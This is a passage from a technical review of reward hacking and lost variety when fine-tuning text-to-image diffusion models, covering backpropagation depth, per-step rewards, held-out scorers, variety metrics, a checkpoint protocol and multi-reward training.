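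Reinforcement learning can also lead to the collapse. In Deng and colleagues' animal experiment, DDPO ended up producing similar pictures for every prompt after 128,000 scored pictures. Reward gradients mainly bring on the collapse after fewer pictures, which leaves less time to notice the problem and stop.

### Does a longer gradient path make it worse?

AlignProp collapsed within two epochs of full backpropagation, which Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed to over-optimisation of the reward. They argued that backpropagating through a small, fixed number of steps also has a drawback, because it favours what the last few steps can change. AlignProp therefore draws the backpropagation depth K uniformly at random between 0 and 50.

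On average, this works like full backpropagation with the early steps given less weight. The last sampling step receives a gradient in almost every update, a step halfway through the chain in about half of them, and the first step in about one in fifty. A correction factor could offset this imbalance, but the paper's formula doesn't include one.

Clark and colleagues found a different problem with long paths. The HPSv2 score had already fallen to 0.312 at K = 30, close to its low value at K = 50, and the gradients grew with depth. For example, if each sampling step lengthened the gradient passing back through it by 10%, the gradient would be about 107 times as long after 49 steps.

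Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, helped but did not close the gap. With K = 50 and PickScore as the reward, a limit of 0.001 improved training substantially, while a limit of 1,000 hindered it. With K = 1, every limit from 0.001 to 1,000 gave nearly the same result.

The gradient at K = 1 was nearly at right angles to the gradients at depths beyond K = 30, so updating the model along one makes almost no progress along the other. This would happen if the contributions of distant steps far outweighed that of the last step.

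A right angle does not prove that the long gradient is wrong, because full backpropagation gives the exact derivative of the score, while truncation leaves part of it out. But the exact derivative reliably predicts how the score will change only for very small changes to the weights. If the score changes erratically as the weights move, a step of ordinary size can overshoot. The low scores at K = 30 and K = 50 fit that explanation.

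Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a loss of variety and Clark and colleagues saw a low score, but these observations don't conflict. A model can have both faults, because oversized gradients could push the weights to a point where every prompt gives one picture, whether or not that picture scores well. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained with a learning rate of 1e-3, five times the 2e-4 that Clark and colleagues used on HPSv2, which may have made unstable gradients more damaging.

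Their explanations are harder to reconcile. If full backpropagation over-optimises the reward, as Prabhudesai and colleagues believe, it should produce high scores, but Clark and colleagues' full-depth model ended with the lowest score of all the depths they tried. The training score of the collapsed runs would help settle this, because a high score would point to an exploited reward and a low one to failed optimisation. In their comparison of depths, Prabhudesai and colleagues give scores for K = 1, K = 10 and the random depth, but not for full backpropagation.

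Later papers can make this evidence look broader than it is. *Text2Stereo* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce left and right views of a scene. It repeats the claim that full backpropagation leads to mode collapse and uses the random backpropagation depth to avoid it, but does not test full depth.

Their results also show that a random depth does not prevent training from improving one reward at the expense of everything else. When they trained only on a score for consistency between the two views, that score rose from 0.414 to 0.985, out of a maximum of 1. The HPSv2 score, which they used to measure how well the pictures fitted the prompt, fell from 0.237 to 0.205.

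Passing the reward gradient through only the last few sampling steps does not prevent collapse. Jena and colleagues used only the last step (K = 1) in all their training runs, with 25 sampling steps and 50,000 prompts, and their models still lost variety. In Clark and colleagues' aesthetic experiment, the truncated versions of their method also eventually produced very similar pictures.

A gradient through the last step alone can fix an astronaut in one pose, even though that step only adds detail. Jena and colleagues explain that the early steps determine which of the many possible pictures will emerge. High noise hides the differences between those pictures, and the sampler settles on one as the noise recedes. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by switching their adapter off for ten sampling steps at a time. They found that the early steps mostly affected the picture's content and the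 late steps its fine detail.

The last step can still have this influence because the same adapter also acts on the early steps, where it can narrow the composition. Clark and colleagues confirmed that the early steps matter by using the trained adapter only at the start of sampling.

The depth K therefore affects how stable training is and how quickly the score rises, but no value of K removes the cause of the collapse. Jena and colleagues also apply their proof to reward dropout, which only replaces one reward with another.

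### One reward for every denoising step

In *Explore or Converge?* (August 2026), Yan, Peng and colleagues propose a different cause. They argue that reward hacking comes from applying one final reward equally to all denoising steps, which encourages shortcuts because it ignores how the steps differ. Early in sampling, the latent is mostly noise and is only weakly connected to the final score. Late in sampling, the composition is settled, and further optimisation mainly exaggerates details.

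Their argument is about reinforcement learning. When they write that existing methods "backpropagate" the final reward, they mean that each step receives the same number. In DDPO's simplest form, the gradient for one picture is

r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

so the same r multiplies the contribution of every step. In a reward gradient, the chain rule gives each step its own derivative. The fault that Yan and colleagues describe therefore doesn't carry over directly to reward gradients.

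They support their account with a theorem that uncertainty about the final image falls as sampling proceeds. For normally distributed data with variance s², the uncertainty that remains at step t is

1 / (1/s² + α_t²/σ_t²)

Here α_t and σ_t are the proportions of image and noise in the latent. The expression falls steadily as the noise decreases. This supports the idea that early steps give little information about the outcome, but it doesn't show that a uniform reward causes hacking.

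Their method, SGPO (Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization), divides sampling into three stages, using the noise level and the rate at which the picture's match to the prompt changes. Each stage has its own reward:

- early: λ_t ‖x_t − x_T‖², which rewards moving away from the starting noise
- middle: r(x_0, c) + ΔE(t) ‖x̂_0(x_t) − x̂_0(x_{t−1})‖², the usual reward plus a bonus for changes between neighbouring steps that bring the picture closer to the prompt
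- late: −½ ‖x̂_0(x_t) − x_0^pre‖², which penalises distance from the picture that the base model makes for the same prompt

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with several reinforcement learning methods. They stopped training each model when its score was close to 6.0, then compared the models on other measures. This prevents a method from looking safer simply because it learned less. The table shows some of the results. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a higher value means more variety. TDPO is an earlier method meant to limit over-optimisation.

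| Model | Aesthetic score (training reward) | LPIPS | PickScore | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 5.514 | 0.646 | 21.29 | 0.243 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.601 | 20.99 | 0.239 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.517 | 21.31 | 0.232 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.653 | 21.56 | 0.244 |

At nearly the same training reward, TDPO had lost a fifth of the base model's variety, while SGPO had lost none. The loss of variety therefore depends on how training reaches a given reward as well as on the reward itself. This goes beyond Jena and colleagues' proof, which covers only the end point of training.

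The timing of the reward may not have made the difference. SGPO also adds a bonus for exploration and a pull towards the base model's pictures, and either could preserve variety on its own. A further experiment, with PickScore as the reward, tests some of these parts separately. It measures variety with the Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are recognisable and differ from one another. The baseline scored 21.91. Using only the middle-stage reward raised this to 22.61, and using a fixed exploration reward at every stage raised it to 22.59, so confining the exploration bonus to one stage added little. All three stages together gave the highest score, 23.92.

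A cleaner test would change only which steps receive the final reward. Yan and colleagues compared giving it to the last step, all steps, or only the middle stage, and concluded that a reward at the last step is too sparse for effective training.

Jena and colleagues' experiments with reward gradients suggest that collapse does not require a uniform reward. Variety still disappears with K = 1, when the gradient comes only from the last sampling step. Even with SGPO, quality declined somewhat in late training, once the aesthetic score had passed about 7. Yan and colleagues attribute this decline to over-optimisation, which they consider inevitable.

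## Measuring exploitation and lost variety during a run

The training reward rises both when pictures improve and when the model exploits the reward, so a run needs other measurements at every checkpoint (saved copy of the model). Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, look for two failures. In semantic collapse the content becomes unrecognisable, and in diversity collapse the pictures become too similar. When they used ReFL and DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score, both methods reached high scores, but prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply.

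### Scoring with a second reward model

The most common check is a held-out reward, a reward model used only to score the results and not in training. In 2023 Clark and colleagues published figures showing how much of a gain remains when the scorer changes. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV in several ways and scored every version with HPSv2 on HPSv2's own test prompts.

| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score | Gain over base model |
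|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 0.2695 | 0 |
| HPSv2 | HPSv2's training set | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3349 | 0.0654 |
| PickScore | HPSv2's training set | 0.2870 | 0.0175 |

The model trained on PickScore gained 21% as much as the model trained on HPSv2. Changing the training prompts had a much smaller effect, leaving 78% of the gain. New prompts are therefore a weak test for reward hacking, because an exploit learned on one set of prompts mostly works on another. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also tests unseen prompts, but adds other reward models and closeness to the base model.

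The other four fifths should not be called hacking, because HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on the preferences of different people doing different tasks. HPSv2's annotators, for instance, had instructions to consider how well a picture fitted its prompt. Training on PickScore does not reward a model for matching tastes that only HPSv2's annotators had, even if those tastes are sound. PickScore may also be harder to optimise in the same number of steps.

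A gain of a fifth is also larger than it seems, because the ordinary generators in Clark and colleagues' comparison all scored between 0.2355 and 0.2786 on HPSv2. The model trained on PickScore beat them all, even though it had never trained on HPSv2. The model trained on HPSv2 gained about twice the gap between the worst and best of those generators. HPSv2 may be less accurate for pictures that score 0.35 than it is for ordinary pictures.

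These figures do not directly test the HPSv2-trained model for reward hacking, because HPSv2 also scored its images. A more direct test is to score them with PickScore. Clark and colleagues did this when they compared ways of limiting overfitting, but they call it only an approximate measure.

It is approximate partly because two scorers can share errors. As a simple model, suppose

training score = q + s + e₁

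held-out score = q + s + e₂

Here q is the quality people would see, s is an error shared by both scorers, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each. If training raises only e₁, the held-out score stays flat and the exploit is easy to spot. But if training raises s, the held-out score rises just as it would if q rose.

PickScore and HPSv2 probably share many errors because both started from the same CLIP network. If that network encodes a texture poorly, both scores can be wrong. Using more scorers may therefore help less than it seems to. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports five scores that its models were not trained on: an aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP similarity and HPSv3. At least two of these, PickScore and CLIP similarity, depend on CLIP.

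Scoring samples with a model built on a different network from the reward model helps detect exploitation. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) uses CLIP similarity as the reward and adds a BLIP-based check to offset the biases of a single architecture. ImageReward also uses BLIP, so it is a convenient check for runs that train on HPSv2 or PickScore, which are both built on CLIP.

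A falling held-out reward is good evidence of hacking, but hacking can also occur while held-out rewards rise. When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO, ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703. Q-Align, which uses a multimodal language model to rate quality, rose from 4.922 to 4.969, and PickScore barely changed (0.240 to 0.239). Yet the model lost more than a fifth of its GenEval score and three quarters of its style coverage. Among the held-out quality scores, only the one from an aesthetic predictor fell clearly, from 6.417 to 5.888.

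### Checking the picture against the prompt

Preference scores combine how good a picture looks with how well it fits the prompt, so an attractive picture can score well even if it lacks an object the prompt asked for. Two kinds of test measure fit to the prompt more directly.

Object-detection tests use prompts whose content software can check, such as "two clocks and a red bench". A detector finds the objects, and fixed rules compare their number, colour and position with the prompt. GenEval works this way and gives a clear result for each picture, but only for prompts of this kind.

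Question-answering tests show the picture to a model that can read both images and text, and ask it questions about the picture. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the questions might be whether there is a raccoon, whether there are dishes, and whether the raccoon is washing them. The score is the share of correct answers. VQAScore asks only whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Questions can also cover style. "Is this a simple line drawing?" would catch a generator that adds rich detail to every picture, which an object detector would miss. The model can answer incorrectly, and the test can miss defects that no question covers, such as a sixth finger on a person standing next to the raccoon.

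Papers on reward gradients do not use these tests consistently. Kang and colleagues measured semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, which are preference scores. Chen and colleagues reported GenEval for their method, D²-Align, which trains on the gradient of a corrected HPS-v2.1 score. GenEval and CLIP similarity both measure prompt fidelity, but GenEval fell slightly, from 0.663 to 0.636, while CLIP similarity rose from 0.315 to 0.323. GenEval is the more independent measure because HPS-v2.1 is built on CLIP.

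Evidence on question-answering scores comes from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked several scores while training Janus-Pro-1B, a non-diffusion generator. Models mostly improved on the kind of score they were trained on. VQAScore and PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. In runs trained on a human-preference score, the measurements began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

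A fidelity test is no longer an independent check once it becomes the reward. *GARDO*, for example, trains on GenEval, so a high GenEval score measures success at the training task and can't also serve as that check.

### Measuring variety

Most measures of variety first pass each picture through a network that turns it into a list of numbers, called features, so that a set of pictures becomes a set of points. Jena and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 40 complex prompts, with the same random seeds, and compared the trained model's points with the base model's. They used 2,048 features from Inception, an image classifier.

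**FID (Fréchet Inception Distance)** compares the centres and the shapes of two clouds:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID to the base model is zero if the trained and base models have equal averages and covariances. It rises when variety disappears, but also when every picture changes style with no loss of variety.

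**Recall** is the share of the base model's pictures that the trained model's cloud still covers. A base picture is covered if its point falls inside a sphere around at least one of the trained model's points, where each sphere reaches to that point's k-th nearest neighbour in the trained model's cloud. Jena and colleagues used k = 10. Recall falls when the trained model stops producing some kinds of picture, but it also falls when a change of style moves the whole cloud. A few outliers can inflate it. If 45 of the trained model's 50 pictures are identical and five are very different, the tenth neighbour of each outlier is one of the copies, so the outlier's sphere is huge and may cover many base pictures.

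**Pairwise perceptual distance** is the average distance between two pictures from the same model. Kang and colleagues used LPIPS and a similar network, DreamSim. For cosine distance with feature vectors z of length 1, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, write

Diversity = E[1 − z·z′] = 1 − ‖E[z]‖²

where z and z′ belong to two independently generated pictures. The right-hand side equals the total variance of the vectors. This measure is the simplest way to test variety within one prompt, because it needs only a handful of pictures and no matching set from the base model, though the base model's value is still needed for comparison.

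An average distance can hide how the pictures are grouped. If a set contains eight copies of picture A and eight of picture B, and the distance between A and B is 0.6, then 64 of the 120 pairs combine A with B and the average distance is 0.32. Sixteen different pictures, each 0.32 from every other, would score the same. Pairwise distance also doesn't measure quality, so a set of random broken images can score very well.

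**Spectral distance**, which Jena and colleagues introduced, measures only the difference in spread. The eigenvalues λ of a covariance matrix are the variances of the cloud along its main axes. The method ranks them by size for both clouds and adds up the squared differences:

D = Σᵢ (λ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − λ₂⁽ⁱ⁾)²

Suppose the base model has eigenvalues (4, 1) and the trained model has (0.4, 0.1), so nine tenths of the variance is gone. The distance is 3.6² + 0.9² = 13.77. If the trained model's cloud has only moved and its eigenvalues are still (4, 1), the distance is 0. The next table compares this distance with FID for four simple clouds.

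| Trained model's cloud, compared with a base model of (4, 1) | FID | Spectral distance | Total variance (base model: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same centre, spread shrunk to (0.4, 0.1) | 2.34 | 13.77 | 0.5 |
| Centre moved by 3, same spread | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Same centre, the two spreads swapped between axes | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Same centre, spread widened to (7.6, 1.9) | 0.72 | 13.77 | 9.5 |

The collapsed model has a much lower FID relative to the base model than the model that only changed style. Jena and colleagues give this as their reason for the new measure. Using FID treats the change of style as damage, though people may want it (the reference mismatch problem).

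The last two rows show limitations of spectral distance. It stays at zero if the pictures lose variety in pose and gain the same amount in background colour. It also gives the same value for lost and added variety, so plotting the total variance beside it helps distinguish them.

In the first row, the larger axis contributes 12.96 of the 13.77. Jena and colleagues therefore offer a second version that compares logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that a tenfold loss counts equally on every axis. In the example, each axis contributes (ln 10)² = 5.30, for a total of 10.60. With small samples, some eigenvalues are zero and have no logarithm. A covariance matrix from 2,000 pictures has at most 1,999 eigenvalues above zero, so with 2,048 features at least 49 are zero. Leaving out the smallest eigenvalues, or adding a small constant to all of them, avoids this.

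Pooling the pictures from all prompts can hide a collapse in variety within each prompt. If differences between prompts account for 80% of the total variance, a model that gives one fixed picture per prompt still keeps that 80%. Variety within prompts therefore needs its own curve, calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged.

### DivGenBench

DivGenBench, Chen and colleagues' test of requested variety, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four features, with one metric for each feature.

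| Feature | What the prompts specify | Metric | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and one of 40 physical features | Average similarity between faces | Lower |
| Style | One of 27 art styles, with varied subjects | Share of a real art collection's range that the pictures cover | Higher |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one of 80 kinds | Difference in object positions between pictures for the same prompt | Higher |
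| Tone | One of 18 terms for saturation, brightness or contrast | Spread of these three properties across pictures | Higher |

The identity metric compares vectors from ArcFace, a face-recognition network. The style metric matches each generated picture to the painting closest in style in WikiArt, a large art collection. It then estimates how many different paintings would be matched if the model made unlimited pictures, and divides that number by the same estimate for a set of real paintings. The tone metric adds the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

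The layout metric compares several pictures generated from the same prompt, which fixes the objects and their number but usually leaves their positions open. A detector draws a box around each object, software pairs the boxes of two pictures so that they overlap as much as possible, and the metric is one minus the average overlap. The other three metrics don't compare pictures from the same prompt, so a run still needs pairwise distances within each prompt.

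The metrics' formulas also leave gaps. The identity, style and tone scores depend on the spread of the whole set, so a model that swapped Baroque and Cubism would score no lower on style. The layout metric divides the overlap by the larger number of boxes. If one picture has three boats and another has only two, in the same positions as two of the three, the overlap is two thirds and the missing boat counts as variety. DivGenBench therefore works best alongside a test of prompt fidelity.

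### Colour and detail

Simple image statistics take almost no compute and can catch faults that reward models miss. Chen and colleagues define three such statistics in their tone metric. Saturation is the mean of the S channel in HSV colour, brightness is the mean of the V channel, and contrast is the standard deviation of the greyscale image.

Their metric uses only the spread of these values between pictures, but a run should log the averages too, because if saturation rises by the same amount for every prompt, only the average changes.

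One measure of fine texture is the share of a picture's Fourier energy above a chosen frequency, excluding the average brightness. Over-sharpening and intricate patterns raise this share, while smooth, glossy surfaces lower it. Doubling the contrast of the whole picture doesn't change the share unless pixels reach black or white, so it adds information beyond the contrast statistic. Another measure is the error after JPEG compression, which Clark and colleagues used as a reward.

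None of these numbers has a correct value, so what matters is the change from the base model's picture, above all on photograph prompts.

### Blind comparison by people

Human evaluation remains the final check. The comparison should be blind, with the models' names hidden and the order random, and the pictures shown must let evaluators see the problem being tested. In one of Chen and colleagues' studies, 20 evaluators saw one picture from each of five models for each of 100 prompts and chose the best for detail, colour, fit to the prompt and overall. This design can reveal ugly or unfaithful pictures but not repetition, because evaluators see only one picture per prompt from each model.

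Jena and colleagues had people compare sets of pictures, which makes repetition visible. For a random prompt, their web page picked nine of the 50 pictures at random, shuffled them and showed the models' sets side by side. People voted separately on quality, diversity and fit to the prompt, and could call the sets equal. The study had 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. A few people voted far more than others, so Jena and colleagues also recalculated the results with equal weight for each person, and the trends hardly changed.

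Chen and colleagues ran a second study to measure variety, using 80 sets of prompts from DivGenBench. For tone, evaluators chose the untrained FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time and the version trained with Flow-GRPO 7.7%, in line with the tone metric.

Small preference studies can detect only large differences between models. With 100 independent votes between two equally good models, either one can easily get from 40% to 60% of the votes by chance. With 400 votes, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%. Repeated votes by one person, or on one prompt, are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

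### A checkpoint protocol

No standard protocol exists, but these measurements can be combined into a workable one. The test set should be fixed before training starts. For example, 16 prompts with 16 starting noises each give 256 pictures per checkpoint. Testing ten checkpoints would add 2,560 pictures to the 8,000 that one of Clark and colleagues' small runs generated for training.

The prompts should all come from outside the training set. Some should include countable objects, some should be for photographs or plain drawings, and some should leave pose and setting open. The sampler, number of steps, guidance weight and adapter scale have to stay the same throughout the run.

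The base model's images are checkpoint zero. It helps to generate a second set from the base model with new starting noise and compute every measure between the two sets. FID, for example, will not be zero even though the model is the same. A change during training is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between these two sets.

Reward gradients can damage a model early in training. One ReFL model was over-optimised after 14 weight updates. The first checkpoints should therefore come after perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 50 updates, then at regular intervals. Measurements at every checkpoint should include the training reward, a held-out reward built on a different network, a fidelity score, the average pairwise distance between images from the same prompt, and the colour and detail statistics. FID, recall, spectral distance and DivGenBench require more images, so they can be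 limited to a few selected checkpoints.

Kang and colleagues plot alignment and diversity against the training reward. This is more useful than plotting them against training steps because fast and slow runs can be compared at the same reward. Reward models use arbitrary units, so each gain is easier to read when divided by the standard deviation of that score among the base model's images. Plotting the least varied prompts separately also helps, because an average over 16 prompts can hide two that have collapsed.

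| Training reward | Held-out reward | Prompt fidelity | Variety within prompts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady or rises | Steady | Improvement, or an error that both scorers share |
| Rises | Levels off, then falls | Steady or falls | Steady | Reward hacking without mode collapse |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Steady | Hacking that the held-out scorer misses |
| Rises | Steady or rises | Steady | Falls | Mode collapse onto acceptable pictures |
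| Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls | Reward hacking and mode collapse together |
| Falls or jumps about | Falls | Falls | Any direction | Failed optimisation |

The clearest sign of hacking is a held-out reward or fidelity score that falls over several checkpoints while the training reward keeps rising. A held-out reward that only levels off is weaker evidence, because the training reward may capture valid preferences that the held-out scorer doesn't measure. If none of the four curves shows a problem but saturation or fine detail keeps increasing on photograph prompts, a blind comparison of the current checkpoint with an earlier one can show whether people like the change.

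## Training on several rewards at once

A held-out reward can reveal an exploit, so an obvious next step is to train on that reward too. An exploit then has to raise the combined score, and it may lower some of the scores that go into it. Suppose each of K reward models gives a picture the score

r_k = q + s + e_k

As before, q is quality, s the shared error and e_k the error specific to one reward model. The average score is then

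q + s + (e_1 + … + e_K) / K

When training combines K equally weighted rewards, an error specific to one reward model counts only 1/K as much as image quality, so training exploits it more slowly. An error that all the reward models share still counts in full. This limits how much adding PickScore to HPSv2 can help, because both started from CLIP and share some of its errors.

Averaging several rewards doesn't remove the errors specific to each reward model. With three reward models, an exploit that raises one score by 3 points and leaves the other two unchanged still raises the average by 1 point. If the generator learns one such exploit for each model and combines them, all three scores rise by 3 points, and so does the average. Averaging stops an exploit only if the exploit lowers the other scores enough to cancel the gain.

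Training on one reward can raise some scores and lower others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone. After 400 steps, CLIP similarity had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another score for how well a picture matches its prompt, by 6.2%. HPSv2 had fallen by 2.8% and HP, a second human-preference score, by 4.4%. Adding ICT as a reward in this run would probably have done little to limit the exploit, but adding HPSv2 or HP could have limited it.

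### Sum, minimum or disagreement

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, R = Σ w_k r_k. Its gradient is Σ w_k ∇r_k, so each reward model's influence depends on both its weight and the norm of its gradient. For their large 2023 model, Clark and colleagues used weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the LAION aesthetic score, because the gradients had very different norms.

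Equal weights would heavily favor the aesthetic score because the two scores have different scales. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, training on HPSv2 alone raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084. With equal weights, one point on the aesthetic score would count about 12 times as much as that entire gain. With the weights they used, one aesthetic point adds 0.05 to the combined reward, and the HPSv2 gain adds 0.17.

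These weights mostly compensate for the rewards' different scales, so a weight of 10 on PickScore does not mean that it matters most. A reasonable way to choose them is to measure the norm of each reward's gradient with respect to the adapter's parameters over a few batches, then start with weights inversely proportional to those norms. The norms can change during training, so it helps to log them throughout.

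A made-up example shows where summing rewards fails. Three reward models, A, B and C, score four pictures for the same prompt. The scores are in standard deviations above the base model's average, which puts all three models on the same scale.

| Picture | A | B | C | Average | Minimum | A minus the average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical base-model picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
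| Better picture | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Picture that exploits A | 5.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 5.55 |
| Picture that exploits an error shared by all three | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.15 |

The average ranks the picture that exploits A above the better picture, even though B and C both score it below a typical one. Its scores from B and C would each have to fall to about −1.15 before the better picture had the higher average. Under the minimum, the picture that exploits A scores −0.6 and ranks below both the better picture and the typical one, but the shared exploit still ranks first, as it does under the average.

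Using the minimum also has drawbacks. If B scores line drawings too low, good line drawings get a low minimum however highly A and C score them. The gradient comes only from the reward model with the lowest score, and that model may change from one step to the next. A soft minimum makes this change gradual by weighting each model's gradient in proportion to exp(−r_k / τ), where a smaller τ brings the result closer to the true minimum. A generator can also raise the minimum by exploiting all three models at once. The experiments described below don't include a plain minimum, so the argument for it here is only theoretical.

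The method in the last column of the table uses disagreement between rewards as a warning. The generator trains on A alone, while B and C only check the result. A large gap between the scores marks the image as suspicious, and training can leave it out or restrain the model on it. B and C don't need to be differentiable because no gradient passes through them, so one of them could be an object detector.

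### Mixing adapters after training

Each reward can also train its own LoRA adapter. Adding the adapters together, each with its own scale λ_k, gives a layer with the weights

W_0 + Σ λ_k B_k A_k

This method, often called a reward soup, lets you try many balances between the rewards without retraining. Clark and colleagues also used it to combine PickScore and HPSv2. But each adapter is trained without any check from the other rewards, so it may already contain an exploit that joint training could have prevented and that mixing only weakens.

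Ba and colleagues compared reward soups with weighted sums on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which generates a picture in four sampling steps. They trained with true reward gradients, using DRaFT-K with K = 2, and four rewards: ICT, HP, CLIP similarity and HPSv2. They then compared each picture's scores with those of the base model's picture. The joint domination rate is the share of pictures that score higher than the base model's on every measure, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every measure.

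| Training | ICT and HP both better | All four better | All four worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum (ICT 2, HP 3, CLIP 2, HPSv2 3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Reward soup, equal scales | 27.0% | 11.2% | 3.7% |

Training on HP alone improved all four scores more often than training on any of the four weighted sums tested, though the sum in the table produced fewer pictures that got worse on all four. One explanation is that HP is a better scorer. It predicted human choices 88.5% of the time on the test data, ahead of ICT (87.6%), HPSv2 (72.9%) and CLIP (60.3%). That ranking needs some caution, because the same group introduced ICT, HP and part of the test data. Still, adding weaker reward models to a good one can evidently make the result worse.

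### Three rewards in a longer run

Liang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that training on several rewards at once delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but that hacking could still dominate after long enough training. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, so no reward gradient passed through the sampler. A second network, the critic, estimated the final reward from the noisy latent at each step, and the update depended on whether the image's actual reward was higher or lower than that estimate.

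One study trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations with CLIP similarity, HPS-v2.1 and GenEval as equally weighted rewards. It also trained a separate model on each reward.

| Model | CLIP similarity | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 0.225 | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| A separate model for each reward | 0.343 | 0.391 | 0.639 |
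| One model for all three | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| A separate model for each reward | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| One model for all three | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

On the newer generator, joint training kept 93% of the gain on GenEval, 73% on HPS-v2.1 and 66% on CLIP similarity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it kept between 55% and 78% of the gain.

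The evidence on hacking itself is a set of example pictures. In those from training on both HPS and GenEval, the objects remain and richer scenes replace the empty backgrounds. The error model predicts this, because a preference score probably penalises empty backgrounds, which GenEval does not measure.

Liang and colleagues did not measure the delay. Part of it may also come from slower learning, since the joint models scored lower on every reward after the same number of iterations. Comparing pictures at equal reward would separate the two explanations. They did make that comparison for a KL penalty, and hacking looked much the same with and without the penalty.

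To handle rewards with different units, they had to change their scheme so that the critic has a separate output for each reward. With a single shared output, the GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.424 instead of 0.499. Reward-gradient training has no critic, so the reward weights have to account for the different units. It also can't use GenEval's pass-or-fail result directly, because that result has no useful gradient.

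### A ceiling for each prompt

Ba and colleagues trace reward hacking to differences between prompts. When they scored 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts with ICT, the highest score varied from prompt to prompt. They argue that existing methods ignore this because they minimise

L = C − Σ w_k r_k

where C is one target for all prompts. If C is higher than good pictures for a given prompt can reach, training pushes that prompt beyond its ceiling, and only exploits can raise the score further.

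Taken literally, this argument fails because C is a constant. Its derivative is zero, so training makes the same updates whether C is 1, 100 or absent. But the highest score a good picture can reach probably does differ between prompts, and plain maximisation doesn't stop at that score for any of them. Suppose good pictures of a plain white mug reach 0.29 on HPSv2, while good pictures of a dragon above a burning city reach 0.33. The objective still rewards pushing the mug's score past 0.29, even if the only way to do so is to cover the mug with ornament.

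Their remedy, Pareto-guided optimal transport, gives each prompt its own targets. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto front. Training then proceeds in stages:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and the Pareto front of their scores becomes that prompt's set of targets.
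2. During training, the method takes new pictures that the front dominates and matches their scores to the targets. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total squared distance, Σ γ_mj ‖R(y_m) − R(x_j)‖², where γ_mj is the share of new picture y_m matched to target x_j. The gradient of this distance passes back through the reward models and the last two sampling steps.
3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o, a model that reads images and text, compares sample pictures with examples of early damage from each reward. If it finds damage, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
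4. Once the remaining rewards look stable, the fixed targets give way to new ones. Each picture now moves towards other current pictures for the same prompt that dominate it.

Unlike plain maximisation, minimising the squared distance has a stopping point, because the gradient shrinks to zero as a picture reaches its target. The targets in the second stage are also modest. If a score is normally distributed, the best of 50 pictures is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the base model can already produce such pictures occasionally. The last stage lacks this protection, because a picture that exploits a reward becomes a target for other pictures if it scores higher on all the remaining rewards.

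In the main run, the checker dropped HPSv2 at step 200 because of oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. It dropped CLIP at step 600 because of pixelated texture and lost detail. Training continued on ICT and HP, and the last stage began at step 800. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time about whether hacking had occurred. The mean and spread of the scores were not reliable signs of hacking.

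Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter.

| Version | ICT and HP both better | All four better | All four worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
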